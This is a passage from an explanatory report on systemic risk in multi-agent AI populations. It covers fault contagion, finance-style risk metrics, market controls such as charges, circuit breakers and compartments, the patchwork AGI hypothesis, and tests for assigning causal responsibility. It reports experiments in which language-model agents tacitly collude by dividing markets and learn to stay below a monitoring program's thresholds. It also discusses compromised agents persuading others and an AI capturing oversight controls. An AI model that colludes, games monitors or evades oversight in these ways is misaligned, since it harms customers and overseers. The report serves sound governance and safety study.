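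The evidence is mixed on whether the problem grows as models improve. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models made more similar errors, but in the study of code, stronger models' failures were less similar to those of other models. All these tests use questions or short programming tasks. An agent's tools, memory and instructions could make its failures more or less like those of other agents, and nobody seems to have measured this in a live population.

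### Faults that spread

Agents can also fail together because one passes its fault to another. Suppose each agent in a large random network could pass a fault to 5 others on average, and passes it to each with probability 0.3. Each fault then directly causes an average of 5 × 0.3 = 1.5 more. With 3 contacts instead of 5, the average is 0.9. This average is called the branching ratio, β, and a single fault can spread to a large share of the network only if β is above 1.

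| | 5 contacts | 3 contacts |
|---|---|---|
| Branching ratio | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| Expected new faults in the fifth round | 7.6 | 0.6 |
| Eventual spread | 58% of agents, if the fault takes hold | about 10 agents on average |

The 58% comes from an equation that Nagaraj and Lee take from the theory of epidemics:

S = 1 − e^(−βS)

Here S is the share of agents that a large outbreak reaches. The probability that an agent escapes, because no affected contact passes it the fault, is e^(−βS). In this kind of network, S is also the chance that a single fault starts a large outbreak rather than dying out after reaching a few agents.

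The number of contacts and the probability of 0.3 are assumptions, but the threshold is a mathematical result for random networks. In a network where every agent had exactly five contacts, one of them would be the agent that passed on the fault, so only four would be left to affect and the ratio would be 4 × 0.3 = 1.2. Nagaraj and Lee expect a threshold in most networks but warn that its exact position depends on the network.

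An overseer also has to count every route by which a fault can spread between agents. Nagaraj and Lee distinguish technical contagion, through shared passwords or tools, from persuasion, in which a compromised agent talks another into a harmful action. Suppose each fault causes, on average, 0.8 more by the technical route and 0.4 more by persuasion. An overseer who audited only the technical route would find a ratio below 1 and conclude that the population was safe. The combined ratio is 1.2, and an outbreak could reach 31% of the agents. Adding the ratios assumes that a persuaded agent can spread the fault by both routes. If it can only persuade others, the larger ratio determines whether a large outbreak is possible, and at 0.8 the population is safe.

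How fast a fault spreads determines how many agents it reaches before anyone reacts. With a ratio of 1.5 and one round a minute, a fault in a very large population reaches about 170 agents on average within ten minutes and almost 10,000 within twenty. A population can therefore become more dangerous even if its agents don't change, for example if staff take longer to answer an alarm at night. Nagaraj and Lee suggest tracking the average number of steps an agent takes between human checks. An operator would need to compare that with how long a check takes.

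### A systemic-risk model from finance

Nagaraj and Lee, who work at the US Federal Reserve, combine shared faults and contagion in a model of what they call a fleet of agents. Their starting point is the harm done by agent k in one period:

L_k = a_k·J + ξ_k

J is a shared shock, such as a bad update to a model that all the agents use. It has size M with probability p and is otherwise zero. The factor a_k is agent k's exposure to the shock, and ξ_k is harm from causes specific to that agent. In a large population, the agent-specific harms average out, but the shared shock does not.

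Nagaraj and Lee use expected shortfall, the average harm in the worst periods. If the average exposure is 1 and the shock is rare enough, the expected shortfall in the worst 5% of periods approaches M·p/0.05 plus the average of ξ, where p is the chance of a shock in a given period. If p is 3%, three fifths of the worst periods contain a shock.

| Quantity | Value | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a shock, p | 3% | assumed |
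| Size of the shock, M | 1 | assumed |
| Average harm from an agent's own causes | 0.15 | assumed |
| Average harm over all periods | 0.18 | derived |
| Average harm in the worst 5% of periods | 0.75 | derived |
| The same with 2,048 simulated agents | 0.752 | simulated |

None of these numbers were measured on real agents. The simulation uses the same assumptions as the formula, so their close agreement confirms the algebra but not that the model describes real agents accurately.

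Harm also increases when agents react to one another. If each agent adds a fraction λ of its peers' average harm to its own, the fleet's harm is multiplied by 1/(1 − λ), so λ = 0.5 doubles it. In a fleet with no shared model or tools, a concentration index would show no problem, but harm can still rise if agents follow their peers more closely in a crisis. Nagaraj and Lee set λ to 0.1 in calm periods and 0.6 in a crisis, again with a 3% chance of a crisis. The average harm is 0.17 across all periods and 0.29 in the worst 5%, however many agents there are.

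No one knows whether real agents behave like this. Nagaraj and Lee cite an experiment by Hansen and Lee in which language models followed their own information 61% to 97% of the time, compared with 46% to 51% for human professionals. That suggests a low λ in ordinary conditions, but no experiment has tested whether λ rises under stress.

Nagaraj and Lee also conclude that monitoring cannot reduce the shared risk of irreversible harm. This result is weaker than it sounds, because it follows directly from their assumption that detection comes only after the harmful action. In their terms, a monitor that could block a transfer before it went through would count as prevention.

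The most practical proposal is to estimate a fleet's risk in two ways. The bottom-up estimate takes the harm each agent could do and subtracts the harm its controls could stop. The same agent can look safe in one state and unsafe in another. In one example, the result is 0.3 × 1 − 1 × 1.5 = −1.2 in calm conditions, when the controls have capacity to spare. In a crisis it rises to 2.2 × 1 − 0.4 × 1.5 = 1.6, because more of the possible harm becomes active and the controls work less well. The top-down estimate predicts total harm from indicators such as concentration, time since the last review and the number of steps between human checks.

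If the two estimates disagree, the indicators leave out something that affects risk. In a simulation, the indicators explained 95% of the variation in risk, but only 53% after Nagaraj and Lee added a hidden cause. Fitting the top-down estimate requires records of past incidents, but a fleet may have had only one shared failure, or none.

### Three buffer metrics for AI developers

Banks must hold more capital against riskier assets. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, proposes that AI developers should similarly take more precautions with riskier models, such as extra testing, isolation or slower deployment. The proposal covers models that developers use internally, including for research, rather than agents in a market. Three metrics would set the size of these buffers:

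- Effective Compute-at-Risk is C × A × R, where C is effective training compute, A is the model's autonomy and R is its reach. A and R run from 0 to 1.
- Cumulative Red-Team Hours are the hours that experts have spent attacking the model to find weaknesses, with each expert's hours multiplied by a weight for independence and a weight for access.
- The Alignment Robustness Score, from 0 to 1, rates how consistently the model behaves safely under attack and during long tasks.

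The access weight is 1 for testers with full access to the model's internals and 0.2 for those who can only send it prompts. If a developer's own staff test for 1,000 hours with full access and an independence weight of 0.5, they contribute 500 weighted hours. A fully independent team that can only send prompts contributes 200 for the same 1,000 hours. Mehta calls the access weights placeholders, and the 0.5 is assumed for this example. A developer can record training compute and testing hours, but autonomy and reach are judgements. Mehta reports no experiments.

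All three metrics describe single models. To assess the sector, a government coordinator would add up the scores across developers. But the total Compute-at-Risk of ten models is the same whether or not they share training data and weaknesses. Mehta therefore proposes that the coordinator also watch for signs of correlated weaknesses, such as a method of bypassing safeguards that works on two developers' models within the same reporting period. The coordinator would need data on shared training data, cloud providers and tools, and developers hold most of this information. Mehta acknowledges that the necessary measurements do not yet exist and that the US agencies proposed for the role cannot compel anyone to report.

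Another weakness is that Mehta defines autonomy and reach relative to the sector's most autonomous and most widely used models. If every model's reach doubled, every R would stay the same, so the total would not show the increase. Mehta sees an advantage in a scale that moves with the frontier, but an overseer watching for a build-up across the whole sector also needs a fixed scale.

### How indicators can mislead

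Missing agents distort some indicators more than others. The database operator's count of total requests is correct even if the operator knows none of the senders. The concentration index is more easily distorted. If a register lists 60 agents spread evenly over three models, the index is 0.33, but if another 40 unlisted agents all use one of those models, the true index is 0.44. Missing links can cause worse errors. An overseer that knew of only half the contacts in the five-contact network would calculate a branching ratio of 0.75 instead of 1.5 and wrongly expect faults to die out.

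Most indicators also lack a known danger level. The database fails above 100 requests a second, but a Herfindahl index has no known equivalent. The branching ratio has a theoretical threshold of 1, but its inputs are uncertain. If an overseer sees a fault spread to a contact on 30 of 100 possible occasions, the true probability is probably between 21% and 39%. If each agent has three contacts, the ratio is then between about 0.6 and 1.2, so the fault might die out or spread widely. Past records are even less informative about shared shocks. If the chance of a shock is 3% a month, an operator has a 22% chance of seeing none in 50 months.

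Figures for a whole population can hide a dangerous subgroup. Suppose that in a population of 1,000 agents, 900 have one contact each and 100 have ten contacts each, all within their own group. The average is 1.9 contacts, so if each contact passes on a fault with probability 0.3, the branching ratio appears to be 0.57. Within the small group it is 3, and a fault that takes hold there will reach about 94 of the 100 agents. If those agents approve payments for everyone else, the average does not reflect the risk to the population's payments. An overseer should therefore calculate each indicator separately for agents that do the same job or share a channel, as well as for the whole population.

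The five indicators would miss some harms. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) presents a taxonomy of risks that arise from interaction, based on earlier studies and two invented scenarios. In the first scenario, AI agents run an electricity network, and the risks include herding among trading agents, tacit collusion, chaotic markets and communication that the agents develop themselves. The second is set in a welfare system, where the risks include implicit social scoring, in which people acquire a rating that nobody set out to create.

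Herding would probably appear as correlated actions, and chaotic markets as sudden changes in load. But colluding agents can keep load low and run on different models, so an overseer would need to compare prices with costs to detect them. Social scoring might involve no failure or sudden change. To find it, somebody would have to follow the same people across many services, and different organisations hold those records.

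## Limits, charges and halts applied to the whole population

An operator that has measured its agent population can respond with rules that apply to all the agents at once.

| Instrument | What triggers it | Who can apply it |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on the total | total load reaches a set level | the operator of the shared service |
| Charge or fine | an agent does something that costs others | the operator or a government |
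| Rate limit or halt | an indicator rises suddenly | the operator; a model provider, for agents that use its models |
| Compartments | none, as they are always in force | whoever runs the service or the agents' channels |
| Diversity requirement | one model's share exceeds a limit | a regulator, or a marketplace that knows its agents' models |
| Entry conditions | an agent asks to join | the marketplace |

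### A cap on the total

For the four agents, the obvious rule is a cap of 100 requests a second. The operator can keep the service up by discarding everything above that. But unless the operator also decides whose requests to discard, the cap gives every firm a reason to send more. Suppose the operator discards requests at random. When all four agents send 40 requests a second, each gets 25 answers. If the others stay at 40, an agent that drops to 20 gets only about 14 answers, while one that rises to 80 gets 40.

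Fixed shares remove this incentive, because an agent gains nothing by requesting more than its share. The operator could give one agent 40 and the others 20 each, but it would have to choose which agent gets the 40, which it could do by rotating the larger share or auctioning it.

Any division also depends on counting the firms correctly. Suppose the operator gives every account an equal share, and firm 1 opens nine more accounts. Each of the thirteen accounts now gets about 7.7 requests a second, so firm 1 gets about 77 of the 100. The operator can keep the total at 100 just by counting requests, but to divide it fairly, it has to know which accounts belong to the same firm.

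### A charge on the higher rate

The operator can instead let each firm choose its rate and charge it 2.5 for sending 40. With the same payoffs as before, the choices become:

| Other agents that send 40 | Payoff from sending 40 | Payoff from sending 20 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1.5 | 2 |
| one | −1.5 | 2 |
| two | −1.5 | −1 |
| three | −1.5 | −1 |

Sending 20 is now the best choice whatever the others do, so the total is 80 and nobody pays the charge. Together the firms earn 8, which is twice what they earn when all four send 40 but less than the 10 they would earn if exactly one sent 40. Unlike the announced hold, the charge works whatever the firms expect of one another. Any charge above 2 has the same effect, because a firm never gains more than 2 by doubling its rate.

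Economists usually recommend a Pigouvian tax, which charges for the harm an action does to others. A tax on each agent's added harm would fail here. When all four agents send 40, the service stays down even if one drops to 20, so no single agent's higher rate adds harm and the tax on it is zero. The outage therefore remains an equilibrium. The operator has to charge for the higher rate itself, even in hours when one agent's rate makes no difference.

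Whoever sets the charge also has to know roughly what the firms gain from the higher rate. If one firm gains 3, it will pay the 2.5 charge and send 40. This does no damage because the total is then 100, and the spare capacity goes to the firm that values it most. But if three firms gain 3 each, all three sending 40 is an equilibrium, and the service fails. The charge also doesn't limit the number of agents, so six agents sending 20 each would bring the service down without paying anything.

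In the Google DeepMind paper *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) apply the idea to a database in which agents store information for one another. An agent that fills it with near-duplicates makes everybody's searches slower and less accurate. The database would compare each submission with the existing entries and charge a high fee for text that was 95% redundant. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that redundancy is sometimes useful, so the fee would need a different measure of value for each kind of problem. An agent could probably lower its fee by inventing facts, unless somebody checked them.

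### Fines for dividing a market

A firm can avoid a charge if the operator cannot see what its agent does. Penalties then have to be large enough to make up for the cases the operator misses. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, give a sufficient condition for deterrence:

p·S ≥ Δπ

Here Δπ is the extra profit per round from breaking the rule, p is the probability that the evidence triggers a penalty, and S is the expected loss from the penalty. At the database, a firm gains up to 2 per round from the higher rate. If the operator detects the violation half the time, the penalty must be at least 4. A penalty of 2.5 is too small if the operator misses more than one violation in five.

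Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested enforcement in a simulated market where two language-model agents ran rival firms. Both firms could make the same two products. Each round, the agents chose how much of each product to make, and a product's price fell as its total output rose. The agents could not talk to each other, but they saw past quantities, prices and profits. Lin and colleagues had found in 2024 that agents in such a market tend to divide it, with each firm specialising in one product, so that they hardly compete.

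The experiment compared three conditions: no rules, a written ban on collusion in the agents' prompts, and a separate program that looked for signs of market division, such as one firm dominating a product. The program issued warnings, then fines of 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, and finally suspensions. A firm that stopped dividing the market could return to good standing. The experiment used all six possible pairings of GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, including each model with a copy of itself. Each pairing played 15 runs per condition, for a total of 90 runs per condition.

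| | No rules | Written ban | Enforced penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with severe market division | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Runs with strong or severe division | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Average division score (0 to 4) | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The written ban made little difference on average, and pairs of GPT-5 Mini divided the market more with the ban than without it. Enforcement lowered the average score in all six pairings.

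Deterrence explains only part of this, because the program had to act in 81 of the 90 runs. It issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, and the first penalty took effect around the fifth round. Many agents therefore seem to have changed their behavior only after a penalty. That may be good enough for a market, where a few bad rounds do limited damage, but not for irreversible harm.

The size of the improvement is also uncertain. The program looked for concentration and specialisation, which the division score also measures, so agents could have improved their scores by learning to stay below the program's thresholds. Total profit fell by 16%, but fines may account for part of this, so the fall does not show how much customers gained. The agents facing penalties also received advice every round on how to recover their standing, while the agents with the written ban did not. In a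 market of two firms, suspending one leaves the other with a monopoly. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues list the two-firm market and the fixed thresholds as limitations.

### Agents that police themselves

Groups of people can often sustain cooperation without a central enforcer, because some members will pay to punish those who contribute too little. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) gave language models the same option in a public goods game. Punishment did not increase cooperation at any model size tested, and agents that contributed more received more punishment. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) summarises a 2025 study by Piedrahita and colleagues, in which reasoning models declined to pay for punishment and free-rode more often.

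In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five agents shared a fishery and could propose, vote on and execute their own rules. When fish were abundant, self-government raised the rate at which the whole group survived by 22.5 percentage points. The advantage disappeared when there were too few fish to keep all five alive, so an operator probably shouldn't rely on agents to ration capacity when there isn't enough for all of them.

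### Rate limits and circuit breakers

Some failures spread too fast for fines to contain them. A circuit breaker slows or stops activity automatically when an indicator crosses a threshold. Tomašev and colleagues suggest triggers such as a rapid increase in transactions, one group monopolising a resource, or agents creating new tools at an unusual rate. The response would escalate from raising transaction costs or limiting the request rates of particular agents to pausing all non-essential activity until somebody had assessed the problem.

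*Critical Market Crashes* (2003) recounts that US stock exchanges agreed to install circuit breakers, which halt trading, after the crash of October 1987. A halt is supposed to calm the market (the cooling-off effect), but it can also speed up trading near the trigger, because traders rush to sell before the market closes (the magnet effect). *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) describes both effects and calls the evidence on price limits controversial.

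Most of this evidence concerns limits on how far a single stock may move, not market-wide halts. *Statistical Properties and Pre-hit Dynamics of Price Limit Hits* (2015) reviews several studies:

| Market | Finding |
|---|---|
| Taiwan, 345 stocks, 1998–1999 | prices speed up towards the upper limit; weak evidence for the lower limit |
| Taiwan, 439 stocks, 2000 | prices speed up towards both limits |
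| South Korea | prices speed up towards the limits |
| Treasury bond futures | prices tend to turn back |

*The illiquidity network of stocks in China's market crash* (2020) reports that sell orders grew the longer a stock was hard to trade, and takes this to confirm the magnet effect. The evidence is indirect, since sellers would probably also hurry in a crash without a circuit breaker. *Critical Market Crashes* notes that France, Switzerland and Israel had strict circuit breakers in 1987 and still suffered some of the largest losses. This is weak evidence, because the three countries may have differed from the rest in many other ways.

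*Comparing effects of price limit and circuit breaker in stock exchanges* (2023) found that, in a simulated market, price limits and trading halts prevented falls about equally well when they had the same range and duration. Erroneous orders caused the simulated falls, and the paper warns that the result may not hold for falls with other causes. It also cites evidence that traders hurry to sell when a stock index approaches the level that triggers a halt.

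AI agents could produce a magnet effect too. Suppose the database operator announces that it will close the service for the rest of the hour whenever the total exceeds 90. Every firm with urgent work then has a reason to send it in the first few minutes, which makes the closure more likely. Agents may instead stay just below the threshold. Tomašev and colleagues expect this of advanced agents and recommend hidden triggers that change over time. Hidden triggers would weaken both responses, but a completely secret rule cannot deter anyone. The operator could publish the penalties and the kinds of behaviour that lead to them but keep the exact thresholds secret.

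Stopping every agent at once can do harm. An agent may have paid for a delivery but not yet booked it, or it may be monitoring a patient. Restarting is also risky. If four agents that together normally send 80 requests a second pause for ten minutes, 48,000 requests pile up. If the service can handle 20 more requests a second than the agents normally send, it needs 40 minutes to clear them, and if the agents send them all at once, it fails again. Tomašev and colleagues call for safe ways to resume work. They also want overseers to track the tasks that a stopped agent has delegated, because the agents doing those tasks may otherwise carry on.

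### Separation into compartments

The operator could also split the database into four copies, each with a capacity of 25 and used by only one firm. An agent that sends 40 then brings down only its own copy and earns 4 − 3 = 1, instead of the 2 it would earn by sending 20. Every firm therefore does best by sending 20, whatever the others do, and the operator doesn't need to impose a charge. A firm that loses less than 2 from an outage may still send 40, but the outage affects no other firm. However, a fifth of the capacity goes unused, and no firm can use what another leaves idle.

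Compartments also limit the spread of faults. In the random network where each fault directly causes 1.5 more, a large outbreak reaches 58% of the agents, or about 580 out of 1,000. Dividing those 1,000 agents into ten isolated compartments of 100 reduces that to about 58. But the isolation has to be nearly complete, because if each affected agent has more than about a 3% chance of passing the fault to another compartment, the fault can keep spreading from one to the next.

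Tomašev and colleagues propose dividing agents into compartments by function, so that an agent that runs code could call an agent with access to data only through a monitored gateway. They would also separate the whole market from the open internet and from real financial systems, and have people check important outputs. They acknowledge that the market is useful only if it affects the outside world, and that every channel that allows this could also let harm out, which they call the leakage problem. The volume of requests could also overwhelm the people who check them.

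### Diversity requirements

A regulator could limit the share of agents that run on any one model. If a population of 100 agents can withstand nine failures but not ten, no model should run more than nine of them, so the population needs at least twelve models. There may not be twelve good enough for the job. Firms could also comply by choosing models with different names that make nearly the same mistakes, like the Google and Writer models that Kim and colleagues compared, so a better rule would limit the measured overlap in errors.

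Nagaraj and Lee recommend limiting dependence on any single model, partly because they assume monitoring comes too late to stop irreversible harm. They add two reasons why firms will not diversify enough on their own. A firm that makes its agents safer also protects others but bears the whole cost. A widely shared model is also an attractive target, since an attacker who finds one weakness can use it against every agent running on that model.

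Using different models does little to prevent collusion. In Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' experiment, mixed pairs without rules had an average division score of 3.22, compared with 2.98 for pairs of the same model.

Financial regulators are addressing concentration by regulating suppliers. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, report that EU law already treats some technology suppliers to banks as critical infrastructure. They expect Britain to designate major AI providers as "critical third parties" by the end of 2026, with governance duties similar to those of financial firms. Such duties may make a provider fail less often, but they don't reduce the number of agents that fail with it. Reed and colleagues also report that a parliamentary committee has recommended AI-specific stress tests, because regulators designed the existing tools for human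 failures. A test that put many firms' agents through the same simulated crisis could show whether they all sell at once, which no firm could find out by testing only its own agents.

### Identity and deposits

Shares, fines and suspensions all fail if a firm can return under a new name. Tomašev and colleagues would therefore require every agent, including those created by other agents, to have a permanent cryptographic identifier tied to a verified legal owner. An agent would also have to deposit money or other assets before taking on a high-stakes task. If an independent AI overseer found that the agent had acted maliciously or negligently, the deposit would go to the injured party or an insurance pool.

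How well a deposit deters violations depends on its size and the chance of losing it. If an agent has a one-in-five chance of losing a deposit of 10, it still profits on average from any violation that gains it more than 2. A larger deposit deters more but excludes small firms. Owners might also divide a risky job among several agents so that each part requires only a small deposit. When four agents cause an outage together, the overseer has to decide whose deposit to take.

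Entry conditions can also drive firms away. Safety checks make an agent slower and more expensive, so careful firms may lose business to careless ones. Tomašev and colleagues suggest safety certificates that would let a firm charge higher prices, but acknowledge that an agent's risks are often hard to estimate in advance.

### The patchwork AGI hypothesis

Tomašev and colleagues designed these controls to address a larger risk, described by the patchwork AGI hypothesis. It holds that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can perform any task humans routinely perform, may first appear in a network of agents, none of which has general ability alone. For example, one agent might plan a financial report and combine the results, while others find company filings, extract the figures and run the analysis. Most safety research assumes instead that AGI would first appear as a single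 system, which its developer could test.

Such a network could form without anyone planning it, because a cheap specialised agent is often a better purchase than the most capable model. Reid and colleagues note that single agents are improving rapidly, which could make such a network less necessary, but the cost argument would still apply.

Tomašev and colleagues propose three signs of collective capability:

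- Groups of agents routinely solve tasks that no member can solve alone, across enough fields to count as general.
- New collaborations between agents produce new abilities at an increasing rate.
- Stable clusters of agents with heavy traffic between them form within the network.

All of these signs are hard to use. The team that writes the financial report already solves a task that no member could solve alone, and the paper does not specify how many fields would be enough. A busy cluster may just be a popular payment service. Tomašev and colleagues accept that the change could be gradual. If so, an overseer would have to track trends in what groups can do instead of waiting for a threshold.

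Their defence has four layers:

| Layer | Examples |
|---|---|
| Market design | charges, circuit breakers, compartments, identity, deposits |
| Baseline agent safety | resistance to manipulation, reliable shutdown |
| Monitoring and oversight | live risk indicators, independent human overseers, simulated attacks |
| Regulation | liability, insurance, limits on concentrated power, international agreements |

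As with agents, several layers are much safer than one only if they fail for different reasons, which Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge. But their proposal uses AI systems to judge contracts, decide on deposits, monitor traffic and test agents. If these systems share a model with the agents they oversee, a single weakness could defeat several layers.

The central registry and controls are another shared weakness. If a company or the patchwork AGI itself captured them, it could disable the defences or use them as weapons. Tomašev and colleagues call for governors who are accountable and incorruptible, but do not explain how to get them. They say many of the measures still need development, and they report no tests of the framework.

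### Bank rules for AI developers

Mehta starts from rules that already exist. The proposed safety buffers for AI developers follow Basel III, the international banking rules written after the 2008 financial crisis. They are one of six mechanisms that Mehta adapts:

| Bank rule | Counterpart for AI developers |
|---|---|
| More capital against riskier assets | more testing and auditing for riskier models |
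| Stricter rules for the most important banks | stricter rules for the most important AI developers |
| Larger buffers when credit grows fast | tighter controls when capabilities grow fast |
| Public disclosure of risks | publication of computing use, safety results and incidents |
| "Living wills" for failing banks | plans for shutting down or retiring dangerous models |
| Technical experts at central banks | a government unit that can check developers' claims |

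The controls that tighten when capabilities grow fast would depend on a Capability Surge Index, which combines recent growth in the sector's total Compute-at-Risk with results from dangerous-capability tests and agent benchmarks. A government coordinator would have to respond publicly to the index but could set the controls itself. Mehta uses recent trends because developers can time their releases to stay below a fixed threshold. The controls could still tighten immediately after a dangerous test result. Mehta argues that rules are more likely to survive politically if they relax during slow periods, but such periods may never come if capabilities keep growing fast.

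Mehta also plans how to respond to specific dangers. Developers, testers and outside researchers would report them to the coordinator, which would pass each report to one of four standing groups. The groups would deal with cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, loss of control, and theft or sabotage of models. Each would have prepared measures, such as isolating a network or revoking access, so nobody would have to work out during a crisis who should act. The groups would be independent of the developers whose reports they received.

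The analogy with banks is weak in several places, most of which Mehta points out. Regulators have no equivalent of a bank's balance sheet for auditing AI capability, and no market constantly reassesses an AI model's risk as investors do a bank's. AI capabilities can change within weeks, while credit cycles take years. Once a dangerous system has spread, nobody has a remedy equivalent to a central bank's loans to failing banks. Bank capital absorbs losses, whereas extra testing only makes them less likely.

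Banks have also got around the rules by choosing favourable assumptions in their own risk models. Basel III now prevents a bank's own risk figure from falling below 72.5% of the figure from a standard method. Mehta similarly proposes that developers publish a standard score next to their own, so that anyone could see the difference.

A coordinator with this much power could come under the influence of the industry it oversees. Mehta suggests a waiting period before officials can join AI companies, and in-house experts who don't depend on the companies' claims. The government could also abuse the system by using safety reports to spy on developers, demanding secret access to their models or punishing companies it dislikes. Mehta concedes that legal limits on the use of the data, court review and expiry dates for the coordinator's powers would reduce this risk but not remove it. Similarly,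 on a smaller scale, a marketplace that sells its own agents could use rate limits against its competitors.

### When nobody can impose a rule

In an open environment, nobody can cap the total or suspend a stranger's agent. Tomašev and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that agents trade in a controlled market. Agents whose owners find the charges and checks too expensive could still deal with one another outside that market. Some infrastructure companies could restrict these agents. A model provider could slow every agent that uses its models, and a payment company could refuse to serve agents without a verified owner. But a firm that runs an open-weight model on its own computers would escape the model provider's limit.

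The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Memo*, from September 2026, summarises recommendations based on a workshop with the Brookings Institution, a US think tank. They consist of five actions:

- **Identify:** develop standard agent IDs and registries of models.
- **Evaluate:** test how agents behave with other agents, including whether they collude or come into conflict.
- **Monitor:** watch continuously and contain problems automatically, at the speed of the agents.
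- **Report:** set up ways to report incidents before they grow into wider failures.
- **Incentivise:** use liability, insurance and purchasing standards to reward responsible behaviour.

The list does not include a cap on total activity or a limit on dependence on one model. Its incentives could work even where no marketplace sets the rules, because courts, insurers and customers can impose costs on firms directly. To do so, they need to know whose agent did what, so the incentives depend on progress with identification. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *When AI Agents Meet* announces a follow-up seminar and lists, among the topics for discussion, which organisations are best placed to carry out the five actions.

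## Dividing responsibility when many agents contribute to a harm

Reid and colleagues describe attribution as tracing an outcome to the agents and principals whose actions produced it. With a single agent, this is mostly a matter of keeping records, but with several, even complete records may not be enough because there may be no single point of failure. Suppose the database operator has complete records of Tuesday's outage, which show that all four agents each sent 40 requests a second, none of them copied another, and the service failed at 160 requests a second. The operator still has to work out what each firm should be held responsible for.

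### Where the but-for test fails

Courts usually start with the but-for test, under which an act caused a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. If agent 1 had sent 20, the total would have been 140, and if it had sent nothing, the total would have been 120. The service would have failed either way, and the same is true for each of the other three agents. According to the test, none of the four caused the outage, although together they did.

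This is a case of overdetermination. *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals* (Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan, 2013) discusses a real example, in which three police marksmen shot an armed barrister during a siege. The post-mortem found three wounds, each capable of killing him, so he would have died even if any one of the marksmen had held fire. Describing the outcome in more detail could preserve the test, since without the first shot he would not have died in exactly the same way. Lagnado and colleagues reply that such details don't matter because the question is whether he died. Similarly, the database's users are no better off with an outage at 120 requests a second than with one at 160.

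The test also fails in cases of pre-emption, where one cause acts before another can. Suppose agent 1 wrongly deletes a table at 9:00, and agent 2 sends the same command at 9:05 and finds the table gone. Without agent 1, agent 2 would have deleted the table at 9:05, so agent 1 does not qualify as a cause under the test, even though it deleted the table.

The but-for test counts too many omissions as causes. Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani (2025), in *Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems*, model a car that hits an obstacle only if neither the driver nor a driving assistant brakes. If the detector that the assistant relies on misses the obstacle while the driver is distracted, the crash has three but-for causes: the driver did not brake, the assistant did not brake and the detector sent no signal. If a passenger could have pulled the handbrake, their failure to do so would be a fourth.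 To distinguish the driver's responsibility from the passenger's, we need to know whose job it was to stop the car.

### Tests for joint causes

The legal scholar Richard Wright developed the NESS test, which asks whether an act was a necessary element of a sufficient set. Agents 1, 2 and 3 send 120 between them, enough to bring the service down even if agent 4 sends nothing. Without agent 1, that set sends only 80, which is not enough. Agent 1 therefore meets the test, and so does every other agent.

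The test needs care in cases of pre-emption, where one agent causes the harm before another would have. Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, use a version in which a set of agents is sufficient if their strategies guarantee the harm whatever the other agents do. Only agent 1 deleted the table, but agent 2's plan to delete it at 9:05 guaranteed that it would be gone by then, so this version holds both agents responsible. That may be right if we are judging their plans rather than their actions.

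The modified Halpern-Pearl definition handles this case better. As Kerkhove and colleagues set it out, a set of acts is an actual cause of an outcome if three conditions hold:

- The acts and the outcome both happened.
- If we change the acts while holding some other facts at their actual values, the outcome does not happen.
- No smaller part of the set meets the first two conditions.

In the example of the deleted table, we hold fixed the fact that agent 2 deleted nothing. With that fixed, the table would have survived if agent 1 had not sent its command, so agent 1 is a cause. Agent 2 is not a cause, because the table would still have been deleted without its command. If we don't need to hold any facts fixed, the definition reduces to the but-for test applied to a set of acts.

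In the database case, holding facts fixed doesn't make any single agent a cause, because the other agents' actual rates keep the total too high. The cause is therefore a group. If the alternative is to send nothing, every pair of agents is a cause, since changing two of them lowers the total to 80. If the alternative is to send 20, three agents must change to lower the total to 100. Kerkhove and colleagues prove that a group whose actions caused an outcome had a strategy to prevent it, provided that the other agents acted as the causal model prescribes.

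Chockler and Halpern define an agent's degree of responsibility as 1/(1 + k), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before that agent's act decides the outcome. If agent 1's alternative is to send nothing, we first stop one other agent from sending, which leaves a total of 120. Agent 1 then decides whether the service fails, so k is 1 and its degree is 1/2. If the alternative is to send 20, we first have to reduce the amount that two other agents send, so k is 2 and the degree is 1/3.

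*HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026), a proposed architecture for investigating AI agents, holds that this grade does not apply under the modified definition, which allows no other variable to take a value it did not actually have. *AUDITA* (2026), a proposed auditing system, recovers the same grade from the size of the cause. Each agent in a two-agent cause gets 1/2, and each agent in a three-agent cause gets 1/3. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how to calculate the grade. *AUDITA* also warns that these grades are not shares and need not add up to 1. In the example they add up to 2 or to 4/3, so an operator could not use them to divide a fine.

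The Shapley value, a method from game theory, does produce shares. We add the agents one at a time, in every possible order, and each time assign the harm to the agent whose addition causes it. An agent's share is the fraction of orders in which it is assigned the harm. If the agents start from zero, the total rises to 40, 80 and then 120, and the third agent added causes the outage. If they start from 20 each, the total starts at 80 and rises to 100 and then 120, and the second agent added causes the outage. In both cases, each of the four agents is equally likely to be in the decisive position, so each has a share of 1/4.

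| Test or measure | Question | Alternative: nothing | Alternative: 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| But-for | Would a change by this agent alone have prevented the harm? | no | no |
| NESS | Did a set of acts that was enough for the harm need this one? | yes | yes |
| Modified Halpern-Pearl | Which acts together form a cause? | those of any two agents | those of any three agents |
| Degree of responsibility | How close was this agent's act to deciding the outcome? | 1/2 | 1/3 |
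| Shapley share | What part of the whole harm falls to this agent? | 1/4 | 1/4 |

### What each agent should have done

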